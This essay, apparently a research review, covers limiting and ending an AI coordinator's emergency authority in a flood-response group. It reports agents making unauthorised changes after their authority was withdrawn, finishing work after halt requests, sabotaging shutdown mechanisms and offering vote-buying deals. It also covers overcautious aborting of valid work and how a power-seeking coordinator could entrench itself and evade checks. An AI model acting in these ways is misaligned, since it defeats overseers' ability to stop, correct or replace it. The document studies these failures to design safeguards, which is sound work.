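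The status tool helped only the agents that used it. GPT checked its status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12, Gemma in 6, Qwen in none, and Fable in 13 of 27. The board should therefore notify A rather than rely on A to check its status in a register.

### Obedience, caution and failure can look alike

A standard task-completion score can fail to show that an agent acted after its authority ended. Santos-Grueiro also used three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an established benchmark, and withdrew the agent's authority just before its first change to an account. GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma each made the unauthorised change in all three runs. The benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only whether the database ends up in the expected state.

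A test can also make the opposite mistake of rewarding an agent for never acting. In another experiment, models could only commit a change or abort it, and were explicitly warned when a required fact was no longer valid. GPT committed only 4 of the 215 invalid changes, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. Sonnet committed none of the invalid changes and 22 of the valid ones. Qwen committed all the valid changes and 207 of the invalid ones.

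GPT's responses expressed a preference for rechecking the facts, which the experiment didn't allow, so its caution may partly reflect an artificial choice. The result still matters for the flood, because a coordinator that drops every order when there is doubt can do as much harm as one that never stops.

A third experiment had agents fix old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then test the code and publish it. A release service held separate approvals for staging, where the code could be tried out, and production, where real users would get it. Each model attempted two tasks twice under each set of conditions. Qwen and Gemma published nothing in 30 of their 32 runs, mostly because they ran out of steps, so counting those runs as obedience would make the least capable agents look the safest.

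GPT, Fable and Sonnet could do the work. In 12 runs across these models, the owner silently withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it, and the service checked only that the code and its destination were unchanged. All 12 agents published to production without authority, and their code passed its tests every time. In 12 more runs, the service also checked the approval, and none of the agents reached production.

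After the refusal, 11 of those 12 agents published to staging, where they still had approval, as instructed if they lost approval for production. The other agent stopped. The instructions also included a command the agents could use to check their status, but none used it before first trying to publish.

A refusal from the equipment can therefore also serve as a notice, especially if it offers a permitted next step. When a gate refuses A, it could reply that A's authority has ended and that A should send its readings to D, the next coordinator. This won't always be enough. In the service tasks, 42 of the changes on the protected route left some authorised way to finish. GPT found it in 30 of these cases, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found it in all 29 cases that its provider didn't refuse.

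### One complete justification at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorisation, under which an action may take effect only if at least one complete and current justification covers it at the commit point. A justification can have five parts.

| Part | What must hold | A's order to open the spillway |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve the action has done so and hasn't withdrawn the approval | The board's grant to A is in force |
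| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | The river is above 3.5 metres |
| Dependencies | The necessary earlier steps are complete | The alarm has sounded |
| Binding | The action is exactly the one that the approval covers | This spillway, opened by one metre |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled this line of work | A's current plan is still active |

All the parts must belong to the same justification. In logical terms, the rule is:

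there is a justification J such that every part of J is valid now

It is easy to write a weaker rule by mistake:

for every part, there is some justification in which that part is valid now

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the difference with a ticket, a record in a work-tracking system. An owner gives approval 3 for a change when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. An owner gives approval 4 for the new version and later withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

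| Justification | Approval in force? | Ticket still at the approved version? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes | No |
| Approval 3 combined with approval 4's version | Yes | Yes | No |

A program that follows the weaker rule finds a live approval and a current version, so it allows the change even though nobody currently approves changing version 8. Each piece of evidence is genuine and current.

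The same mistake could release water from the spillway onto a road. Suppose the engineer approves an opening at 13:00 based on forecast 7. Forecast 8 arrives at 13:30, and a colleague approves an opening under it, then withdraws that approval after learning that people are still on the road below. If A's software combines the engineer's earlier approval with forecast 8, the order to open the spillway appears valid.

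To prevent this, every piece of evidence carries its justification's identifier, and the service rejects any mix of evidence from different justifications. The owners have to issue their evidence honestly and never reuse an identifier. One invalid justification doesn't invalidate another. If approval 4 were still in force, the change could go ahead on that approval alone, even though approval 3 is out of date.

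Mixed approvals appear only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed, but simpler failures have occurred in real products. He collected 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running an approved command with different arguments. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, after a user approved a script, OpenClaw could run a rewritten version of it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't indicate how common the problem is across products.

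The check and the action also have to happen as one indivisible step. If A's software checks the grant and then sends the order, the engineer can withdraw the grant in between. Santos-Grueiro tested this gap with an approval service and a separate ticket service. All 15 requests went through when the withdrawal came after the sender's last check.

An indivisible step is difficult when the board keeps the grant and a distant gate carries out the order. For this case, the approval service issues a reservation, a single-use permission for exactly one action that expires quickly. The gate uses up the reservation as it acts. The price is that a later withdrawal doesn't cancel a reservation that the service has already issued. The longest possible delay between issue and use is:

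lifetime of the reservation + 2 × clock error

If a reservation lasts 30 seconds and each clock may be wrong by five seconds, the gate could still act on the reservation 40 seconds after it was issued. A shorter reservation shortens this period but, like a shorter lease, is more likely to expire on a slow radio link.

Very strict premises can also block valid orders. When 16 requests for the same ticket arrived at once, only one succeeded, because it changed the version on which the other 15 depended. Conditions in a flood change every minute, so if the engineer's approval names a river level of exactly 3.52 metres, it will be useless almost immediately. The approval should give a range instead, such as any level above 3.5 metres.

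### Asking a running agent to stop

In the experiments above, the instructions told the agent that its authority could end. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested what happens when a server sends an agent a request to stop. The request is a line of text in a fixed format, which he calls the Recuse Signal, followed by a plain instruction to issue no more commands and report back. It relies on the agent's cooperation, just as a robots.txt file relies on web crawlers to comply with a request to stay away from a site.

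An agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After its first or second command, the halt request appeared either in that command's output or as a separate message in the conversation. Munirathinam first tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. He later repeated the command-output version with GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

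| Model | Where the request appeared | Mentioned the request | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Separate message | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

These results show that an agent can learn of a request to stop without acting on it. Moving the request out of the command output made the OpenAI models acknowledge it every time, but they still finished the remaining checks and often mentioned it only in their summary. Gemini stopped in 80% of runs, so the failure isn't common to all models.

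How reliably a model stopped when told to also didn't predict how reliably it would obey a request not to start. In a separate experiment, the server asked agents not to begin work. GPT-4o-mini complied in all 20 runs and Gemini in only 11, although Gemini had complied more often in the halt test. The board therefore can't predict how A will react to losing its authority by checking whether A turns down tasks it never had authority to do.

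The two studies differ in more than their models, so the strong results of GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 after a notice don't establish that agents have become much more obedient since these older models. Santos-Grueiro's instructions stated the rule, while Munirathinam's agents received a request in the middle of a task without any coaching about it. The remaining commands were also few and harmless. Some agents may have been wrapping up, although under the signal's specification an unfinished task is no reason to continue.

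Munirathinam then tried a method that doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. He put an interceptor around the agent, a program that scans every tool result and ends the run as soon as the halt line appears. On a simulated task with six models, it stopped all 120 runs with a halt request and none of the 60 runs without one. Without the interceptor, agents stopped in only 28 of 120 runs on the same task, and 20 of those were Gemini runs.

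The perfect score is expected, since the program doesn't give the model a choice. It shows that the interceptor worked with six models' ways of calling tools, but it doesn't measure their willingness to stop. Halting A with the interceptor, like ending A's process, would not affect B, C or any orders already sent. Because the halt line is ordinary text that someone could insert into A's gauge readings, the flood group's interceptor should accept only a halt signed by the board.

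### When the framework's stop control fails

Even an obedient agent can fail the test if the software that runs it keeps going. Most developers build agents on a framework, which calls the model, runs its tools and provides controls for approval, cancellation and time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks. Zhu and Wang cite the study as evidence of the gap their shutdown protocol has to close.

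Khan tested the frameworks with small programs that contained no language model, so the results couldn't depend on how a model behaved. Each program recorded exactly when an action took effect. Khan compared the results with what an operator would expect: nothing that needs approval happens before the decision, a rejected action never happens, no action happens twice after a pause, and nothing more takes effect once the operator sees that the run has stopped.

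| Control | Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Another branch acts during the pause | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
| Resuming after approval | An earlier action happens twice | LangGraph, LangGraph.js |
| Cancellation | An action takes effect after the run appears cancelled | All six, in at least one configuration |
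| Time limit | An action takes effect after the reported timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI, the sixth framework, has no step for human approval before an action and takes human feedback only afterwards. When its time limit passed, the caller still had to wait for the late action to finish. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan tested a limit set in the surrounding program.

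The approval failure is particularly relevant to a coordinator. Suppose A issues two orders in one step, to evacuate the lower town and to open the spillway. The framework pauses the evacuation until the engineer approves it, but the spillway order is on a separate branch and goes ahead. By the time she rejects the plan, the spillway is already open. Answering faster wouldn't have helped, because in Khan's tests the other branch acted before the framework returned control to the operator.

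Khan then tested four live models in LangGraph on three tasks that tended to produce this pattern. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The count ranged from 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o to none of 300 with a DeepSeek model. It happened every time a model issued the risky combination. When every action had to pass through a separate gate outside the framework, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs.

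These figures don't measure how often the failure happens in ordinary use, because Khan chose tasks that would trigger it. On tasks from τ-bench, models mostly made one change at a time. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that required two linked actions, such as deploying software and notifying people, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. A flood coordinator has many such jobs.

Santos-Grueiro found a related gap in another framework, LangChain. LangChain shows the agent the current state when the agent requests a change, but once a human approves the request, it carries out the change without checking the state again. In 23 runs where the owner altered something while approval was pending, all 28 pending changes went through without authority. The model had no turn between the owner's alteration and the action, so even a perfectly obedient agent could not have stopped it.

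### What small tasks can't show about a coordinator

In all these experiments, stopping did little more than leave a task unfinished, but for A it could be dangerous. Suppose A calculates that a dam will overflow in ten minutes unless A opens the spillway, and the engineer withdraws its authority because she trusts a faulty gauge. A then has a serious argument for sending one more order. None of the tests gave an agent a good reason to believe the withdrawal was a mistake, so they can't show what A would do.

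Stronger pressure may affect whether agents stop. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

The tasks were also short. Agents in the service study could call the model at most 16 times, whereas A might do so hundreds of times in six hours. A notice that is easy to spot in a short exchange could be missed among gauge readings, objections and reports from seven other agents. GPT-4o missed halt requests even in a few lines of command output, which suggests that this is a real danger.

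Most of the tests also followed a single agent, but a coordinator acts mainly through others. Half of Santos-Grueiro's coding runs involved delegation, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate its effect. Even if A had a perfect result, the board would learn very little about B and C, which could become zombie agents that keep working after A has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry.

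Tests of the equipment carry over to a crisis much better. If every order must pass through a gate that checks the grant, and the gate's information is current, the gate will block A's order whether A is confused, under pressure or convinced that it is saving the town.

### A test procedure for the flood group

The board needs a test that covers both the agents and the equipment. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a useful starting point, although it covers whether agents stay within a grant that is still in force. The researchers ran four models on 286 tasks and found unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They left the forbidden action possible, because otherwise the test couldn't show whether an agent was willing to keep the rule. They also left an authorised way to finish, and judged completion and authorisation separately.

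With simulated gates and pumps, the board could proceed like this.

1. **Run each task with the grant in force.** Set aside any task that A can't complete, because A's failure to act there says nothing about obedience. Keep the successful runs to check later that A doesn't stop without a reason.
2. **Withdraw the grant at different moments.** Do it before A makes a plan, after A has read its grant, between A's last check and the commit point, and while one of two linked orders is waiting for approval.
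3. **Vary the signal.** Repeat each withdrawal with no signal, with a notice and with a status register. Record when the notice reached A, and count only the orders that A sent afterwards as disobedience.
4. **Let A ask the engineer.** In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents that consulted their principal before finishing overstepped 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the others. This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, but the board should know whether A asks when it is unsure.
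5. **Keep watching after A reports that it has finished.** It may still send another order, and B, C or a timer may act later.
6. **Test the equipment without a model.** Send each controller a fixed set of invalid orders, including a delayed order from A, an order from C under A's old grant, and one that combines parts of two approvals. Then send valid orders from D. As Liu and colleagues point out, a test that counts only refusals can miss a system that has stopped accepting legitimate work.
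7. **Break one connection at a time.** The board can then tell which link caused a failure, as Liu and colleagues could with their relay.

The board should take the results from position sensors and flow meters, not from A's account of what it did. For every withdrawal, it should record whether A received the news, whether A sent another order, whether any controller accepted one, and whether D could take over.

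A handful of clean runs isn't enough to show that an agent reliably stops. Sonnet's zero failures in 36 runs after a notice are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, even if each run counts as independent. An agent that ignores one withdrawal in a hundred would still pass 300 independent runs about 5% of the time, so the board needs roughly 300 clean runs before it can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. Repeating one flood 300 times wouldn't be enough, because the runs would have too much in common to count as independent.

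The final test should run for hours and involve the whole group, with people in their real roles and more messages than anyone can comfortably read. In some rehearsals, the engineer should withdraw A's authority for a reason that A can see is wrong. The board may decide to accept a coordinator that argues with her, or even occasionally sends another order afterwards. But if a gate carries out that order, the board should repair the gate before letting any agent coordinate the response to a real flood.

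## How temporary authority becomes permanent

Even if every gate reliably rejects A's orders once A's grant ends, A could still be coordinator a year later because nobody has ended the grant. The board may have renewed it for a second storm and then extended it to a few more canals, while the agents stopped using their old procedure for joint decisions.

A is entrenched when removing it has become hard. If the board could remove A tomorrow and the group would cope, A isn't entrenched, even after a year in office. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction on a far larger scale. It describes a path on which people hand important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose meaningful influence over them, and finally have no realistic way to regain it. Delegation doesn't lead there as long as people keep the right to decide, replacements for the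 systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that none of this requires hostile machines, and that whether a system seeks power depends on the system and its constraints.

The same is true of the flood group. A could become entrenched in six ways, and in each of them it may be doing exactly what the board asked.

### Rome's six-month limit

The Roman Republic had an office much like A's. In an extreme emergency, a dictator received full authority for at most six months in order to preserve the constitution, not change it. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once.

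Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the office of dictator succeeded because the dictator was only somewhat more capable than the people around him, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and would have lost his reputation and political standing if he had refused.

The Roman dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. When Sulla revived it in 82 BC, his army had already taken Rome, and his dictatorship had no time limit and included the power to rewrite the constitution. He later resigned voluntarily. Caesar's first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted eleven days. He became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC, shortly before a group of senators killed him. Each man took office on new terms, with an army that nobody in Rome could resist, so the old six-month limit never applied to him.

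Rost asks what would happen if a superintelligent AI held a limited office of this kind. All three Roman conditions depend on other people being able to watch the holder, judge its performance and punish it. An agent far more capable than its overseers would therefore weaken all three at once. Ordinary institutions tend to fail less completely. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, for example, but legislators can still question and replace its leaders.

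The flood group differs from Rome in several ways, some of which work in its favour. A isn't superintelligent, and its overseers can check much of its work against a gauge. The board can also enforce the limit mechanically, which Rome couldn't, because a fence on a gate works however many floods A has handled well. But A has no political career to lose, and Rost notes that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the official isn't a person. The board can replace A with D, but if both run on the same model, D will probably have the same faults. Rost considers only a single agent, but suggests that several agents checking one another might avoid some of these failures.

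### The emergency is never declared over

Floods rarely end at a clear moment. After the river falls, the reservoirs are still full, the ground is still soaked, and more rain may be forecast. Each of these is a fair reason to keep A for another day. If the grant lasts "until the emergency ends" and nobody has the job of declaring the end, it can continue indefinitely.

Governments have kept states of emergency in force for decades. Egypt's began after the assassination of President Sadat in 1981 and lasted until 2012. Emergency powers can also remain after the emergency formally ends. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law before ending it in 2017.

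A change in the stated reason for a grant is a useful warning. If the board appointed A because the river was rising half a metre an hour, but cited full reservoirs when it last extended the grant, it is dealing with a different problem and should decide afresh whether it needs a coordinator. At each extension, someone other than A should have to name the reading that would end the grant, because without one the emergency has no defined end.

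### Renewal becomes routine

An expiry date helps only if somebody seriously considers letting the grant expire. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's November 1979 emergency over Iran every year since, and in 2025 more than 40 national emergencies were in force, most of them supporting economic sanctions. These renewals show how little an annual deadline achieves when the office that holds the powers also renews them. The act also requires both houses of Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for decades they largely ignored this duty.

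Routine makes a large difference over many renewals. Suppose the voters consider A's case afresh each time, with an 80% chance of renewing. The chance that A survives ten votes is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If they approve almost automatically, with a 99% chance each time, it becomes:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Ackerman's rising majorities make later renewals harder to win, but they don't ensure that voters read the evidence. The board should watch for approvals that arrive within seconds, reasons copied from the previous renewal and a long run of votes without dissent, which suggest that voters are approving renewals without considering them. The board can test this by occasionally submitting a practice request that voters ought to refuse.

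### The holder controls the evidence

If A writes the reports that the other agents use to judge it, A can remain coordinator without having to win an argument for staying, even if its reports are honest. A may be the only agent that forecasts what would happen without a coordinator, and it may honestly predict that the town would flood. When the town stays dry, this looks like proof that A was needed, though the river might have stayed low anyway.

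Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested what happens when a powerful agent can also mislead the others. In the simulation, SovSim, four agents running on the same model share a pool that starts at $120. Each agent takes some money every round. What remains then doubles, up to $120, so a full pool refills if the agents together take no more than half of it. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses.

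In the basic game, all four agents choose at the same time and may take up to $30 each. In the other games, a leader chooses after seeing what the others took. The table shows how much less often the pool lasted all twelve rounds in the games with a leader than in the basic game, averaged over eleven models.

| Leader | What it may do | Fall in survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | Take up to $30, like the others | 34.5% |
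| King | Take everything that is left | 72.7% |
| King that announces the size of the pool | Also give the others a false figure | 87.3% |

Most of the harm came before the leader could misreport anything. GPT-5 kept the pool going in all five runs with a boss and in none with a king, which is a good reason to limit what a leader can take, whatever its character. GPT-4o kept the pool going in all five runs with an ordinary king, but in only three when the king controlled the announcement. With only five runs per game, the results for single models are less reliable than the overall pattern.

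Detecting false reports wasn't enough to save the pool. In a separate test, o4-mini correctly judged whether the king's announcement was true on all 50 questions. Its pools still collapsed after 1.2 rounds on average when the king could misreport, because the subordinates couldn't stop the king from taking the rest. The flood agents likewise need both gauges that A doesn't control and a vote that can remove A.

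Before a vote on renewing A's authority, the board can set aside everything that A, or an agent it directs, wrote for the voters. If the voters then lack enough information to decide, A controls the evidence, even if all of it is true.

### Nobody else can take over

A language model doesn't forget a skill after a few months without using it, but the notes, instructions and credentials that an agent also relies on go out of date. After a season under A, D may not know that one of the gates now sticks, and its access to another reservoir may have lapsed. The engineers do lose skills when they don't use them.

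This route is hard to see because keeping A in charge becomes the right decision. If nobody else can run the defences safely, removing A in bad weather would endanger the town. Each postponement gives A more experience and the others less, so the next is easier to justify.

The board can measure how much the group depends on A by having D run the group for an hour on a calm day without A's help. The board should record how long D takes to gain control, which credentials fail and what D has to ask. If the handover takes ten minutes in spring and forty in autumn, the group is becoming dependent on A. If the board cancels the exercise because running the group without A would be too dangerous, the dependence is already serious.

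### The powers are put to new uses

Rost describes three ways in which a capable agent's mandate grows. In the flood group, they might look like this.

| How the mandate grows | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The principal adds tasks because the agent did well | After the flood, the board asks A to manage the summer drought | Rules that make the mandate hard to extend |
| The agent exceeds its mandate in a crisis and gets approval afterwards | A shuts off a burst water main outside its area, and the board is grateful | Crisis procedures agreed beforehand |
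| The boundary is unclear | Pumping affects the electricity bill, so A starts to buy the power | An independent body that decides what the mandate covers |

Each of these steps might be a good idea, and the board may properly authorise all of them. But after a dozen sensible decisions, the board could end up with a permanent manager for all its water and power, which it would never have chosen to appoint.

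A monthly count of agent A's orders by purpose would show whether its temporary authority is becoming permanent. The board should compare the orders with the original grant, not the latest version, because each extension makes the next one look small. Approvals given after A has acted should be counted separately, because approval is hard to refuse once an action has succeeded.

### The rules of removal are changed

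Authority can become harder to remove without anyone intending to protect its holder. The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress can't make binding decisions this way, and Congress amended the act in 1985. Ending an emergency this way now requires the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency at the Mexican border, but President Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

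Votes to remove someone also depend heavily on how the group poses the question. In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and write their own laws as short computer programs, which take effect automatically once a majority votes for them. When fish are scarce enough, the catch can't feed all five. The agents often proposed laws that would remove a named member, but only 1.6% of these passed.

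Rehm then took one law from these simulations and put different versions of it to eight models, in about 2,400 ballots.

| What the ballot showed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Removal now, with the agent's name | 8.3% |
| Removal in a later round, with the agent's name | 32.6% |
| Removal in a later round, without a name | 54.7% |

Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they hadn't simply overlooked what the unnamed version would do. Timing seems to matter more than the name, since in a follow-up, an immediate removal described only by the number of agents affected still got just 15.0%.

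This is a reason to settle the rules for removing a coordinator before anyone holds the office. The comparison has limits, because expulsion from the fishery is permanent, while A would only go back to running its reservoir. Voters may therefore find it easier to remove A.

Strict proof requirements can also protect a holder. In another of Rehm's tests, the voters learned that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the proposal included. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the agent wouldn't survive its removal lowered support by only 10 points. The board should therefore be able to end A's grant without proving that A did anything wrong. Otherwise, a coordinator that has done nothing wrong but is no longer needed will be the hardest to remove.

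This route leaves the clearest trace of the six. Any change during A's term to who votes on A, how many votes removal takes or what evidence removal requires is a warning sign. The grant can require such changes to wait until the next coordinator takes over.

### The iron law of oligarchy

*Political Parties* (1911), by the sociologist Robert Michels, describes several of these routes together. Michels studied socialist parties and trade unions because they were committed to democracy, and found that the same few leaders kept running them.

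Michels argued that large organisations need officials because thousands of members can't meet to settle every question. The officials gain experience that the members lack, and they control the organisation's money, newspapers and meetings. Most members are busy, and many are grateful to have someone else do the work. Over time the officials become hard to replace, and they start to treat threats to their own position as threats to the organisation. Michels concluded that every large organisation ends up under the rule of a few, and called this the iron law of oligarchy.

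"Law" is too strong a word. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Lipset, Trow and Coleman, examined an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other, so members always had an experienced alternative to the current leaders. The flood group can do the same with little effort by keeping D trained, informed and ready to take over.

In *Democracy by Design* (2018), Jeremy Pitt, a computer scientist, and Josiah Ober, a historian of ancient Greece, address Michels's problem in multi-agent systems. The problem can arise in groups of agents that can amend their own rules, because a few members that gain control of the rule-making can use it to stay in control. Their design builds on what Ober calls basic democracy, in which members govern themselves collectively to prevent tyranny, and taking part is a duty as well as a right.

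Software agents can fulfil such a duty more easily than people can, because they don't get bored in meetings and can read a renewal file in a few seconds. This weakens one of Michels's premises, that members are apathetic. But the leader still has more information than the members, and agents that vote without examining the evidence are not meaningfully participating.

*Can Justice Be Fair When It Is Blind?* (2018), by Cédric Perret, Simon Powers and colleagues, uses an evolutionary model to study how opinions of a leader spread. Over many generations, simulated leaders can become more or less despotic, and followers more or less tolerant. Followers judge a leader by how they are treated and by what their neighbours report, and the leader stays in power if the group is satisfied overall.

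Leaders became much more despotic when the social network centred on a small, well-connected clique. The leader treated the clique better, and the clique spread its good opinion of the leader to everyone else. More connections among ordinary followers limited despotism without abolishing leadership. The agents studied were simple mathematical ones, not language models, but the same thing could easily happen in the flood group. B and C owe their authority to A and are in touch with many of the other agents. If those agents hear about A mainly from B and C, the reports will be favourable. Direct contact between the reservoir agents and the pumping station agents would give them a fairer picture of A.

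### Influence without office

Suppose A's grant has ended, its credentials no longer work, and the eight agents make decisions jointly again. A suggests a release plan and everyone adopts it, as they do with nearly all its suggestions. A may still be deciding for the group, even though it commands nobody and isn't refusing to give up its office.

Language-model agents can develop this kind of inequality without anyone being appointed. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 agents over 30 rounds. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no relatives. The agents discussed how to divide the work, but each then chose its own, without votes or enforcement. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals.

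Authority stayed unequal throughout. An agent's authority was closely related to how many proposals it made, but how much it communicated and how well off it was had no clear effect. Ji and colleagues conclude that durable authority comes from setting the agenda. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because an agent that makes more proposals also has more chances to have one adopted.

Inequality can also come from early luck. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, analysed more than 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents. The agents in each group had the same model, prompt and tools. Reasoning that attracted attention early tended to attract more, so the agents that produced it stayed at the centre of the work. In large groups, the busiest tenth of the active agents did as much as 34% of the work. The effect grew with group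 size, so it should be milder among eight flood agents than among hundreds.

This inequality calls for different remedies from refusal to leave office, because fences and revoked credentials don't stop agents from following a suggestion they all like. The board could have each agent write down its own plan before seeing A's, or let a different agent speak first each time. A's influence isn't necessarily a fault, since its plans may be better. The board should check whether the others can reject A's plans without being penalised, and whether they do reject the bad ones. It can test this by including a few flawed plans under A's name in a rehearsal.

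### Elections that never remove anyone

An agent can also keep its office by winning every election. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents played a game over 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before the agents split it equally. A manager saw what each agent gave and could reward or punish it. In most of the experiments, the agents elected a manager every five rounds.

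When all five agents ran on the same model, they re-elected their first manager in all 27 elections. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48, and in those cases Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 merely took the job from each other. (In AgentElect, the fishery simulation by Faulkner and colleagues, elections seemed to protect groups from bad leaders, so elections don't always fail.)

Managers stayed in office because the agents who opposed them split their votes among several candidates, and the candidate with the most votes won. No manager refused to leave. With five voters, a manager that votes for itself and has one supporter wins if the other three each vote for a different candidate, even though all three want it replaced. If the five voted separately on whether the manager should stay, they would remove it by three votes to two. The flood group should therefore hold a separate vote on whether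 A stays, and only afterwards choose any successor from the board's ranked list.

Voters often had little reason to replace their manager, which weakens Seyedin and colleagues' interpretation of the low turnover as a sign that elections fail to correct bad leadership. In the mixed groups, agents contributed something at least 99% of the time. In the other groups, every candidate was a copy of the same model, so a new manager would probably have behaved like the old one.

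When the manager earned no salary, only Claude and Qwen Plus offered other agents private deals for their votes. When the manager earned five extra tokens a round, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok did too, and only GPT-4o never did. The researchers ran each set-up just five times and sorted many of the messages with an automatic classifier that nobody had checked against human judgement. Still, the result suggests that the board should avoid giving A more computing power, better performance scores or priority for its own reservoir while it is coordinator, because these would give it a reason to stay in the role.

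### If the holder does want to stay

An agent that wants power can deliberately use the same six routes. It can keep finding new dangers, write a persuasive renewal file, and volunteer for every extra task so that the other agents never practise those tasks. To an observer, this may look the same as diligence.

The warning signs also become less reliable, since A may know what they are. It could arrange for an ally to cast a dissenting vote, or help D through the handover exercise but withhold what D would need in a real flood. The board should therefore choose the timing of its checks without telling A, and get the results from sources that A can't influence.

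Good conduct early in a term is weaker evidence of good conduct at its end than one would hope. In the SovSim runs that Borah shows in detail, the pool lasted all twelve rounds under a king. The king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, when there were no later rounds to save for. A coordinator that knows when its grant will end may change its behaviour in a similar way just before then, so the last half hour of the grant deserves closer supervision than the first.

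The board also cannot rely on a model's general attitude to losing its place. When fish were desperately scarce in Rehm's ballots, voters accepted their own removal in 91% of votes if the prompt included a sentence about duty to the community, but in only 2.5% if it included one about self-interest. A few words in A's instructions, such as "protect the town at all costs", might have as large an effect on A's willingness to step down.

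Rost considers three ways a very capable agent could remain under control: it sincerely accepts correction, its design makes evasion impossible, or it lacks the ability to evade control. Nobody has shown how to guarantee either of the first two for a superintelligent agent, and the third contradicts the assumption that the agent is superintelligent. With an agent of A's abilities, the board has a much better chance of making evasion impossible in practice, as long as the board installs its fences, keeps its own keys and trains a successor before A becomes indispensable.

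### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have given one language-model agent emergency powers over a group, ended the emergency, and tested whether the agent returned them. The closest studies each lack an essential part of this test. In SovSim, the king keeps the role for the whole game. Rehm included a "dictator" that could pass laws without a vote, but it kept this power until the end. The managers studied by Seyedin and colleagues could lose an election, but the game then replaced them automatically, so they had no chance to refuse. Santos-Grueiro withdrew authority from agents that could carry on without it, but that authority was permission to finish a task rather than an office that directed other agents.

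A proper test would need a coordinator that gains something by staying in charge and has the means to do so, such as working credentials or agents that still obey it. The coordinator would also have to be able to recognise that the emergency had ended. In some runs, the researchers should give it a plausible excuse to continue, such as a doubtful forecast of more rain. They would record whether it announces the end itself, asks for an extension, quietly keeps giving orders or hands over incomplete information. They should repeat the test after one, five and twenty emergencies, because an agent that steps down the first time may not do so once the group depends on it.

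## Returning to the ordinary arrangement

Suppose the board lets A's grant end at 18:00, and every gate and pump rejects A's orders from then on. The eight agents have their old powers back, but their situation has changed since noon. The pumps still run at speeds A chose, the other reservoir agents haven't planned a release of their own for six hours, and people in one town are still indoors because A had the warnings agent tell them to stay there.

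Reversion therefore has to bring back more than powers.

| What returns | What this means in the flood | If it doesn't return |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Each agent decides about its own installation again, and all eight settle joint questions | The others go on treating A's messages as orders |
| Practical control | Each agent can run its equipment with its own credentials and its own plan | An agent has the right to decide but can't act |
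| Information | Each agent knows what A changed, and why | An agent makes a good decision for the river as it was at noon |
| Decisions | Someone with current authority has kept, changed or cancelled each of A's orders | A's orders continue to govern the group |

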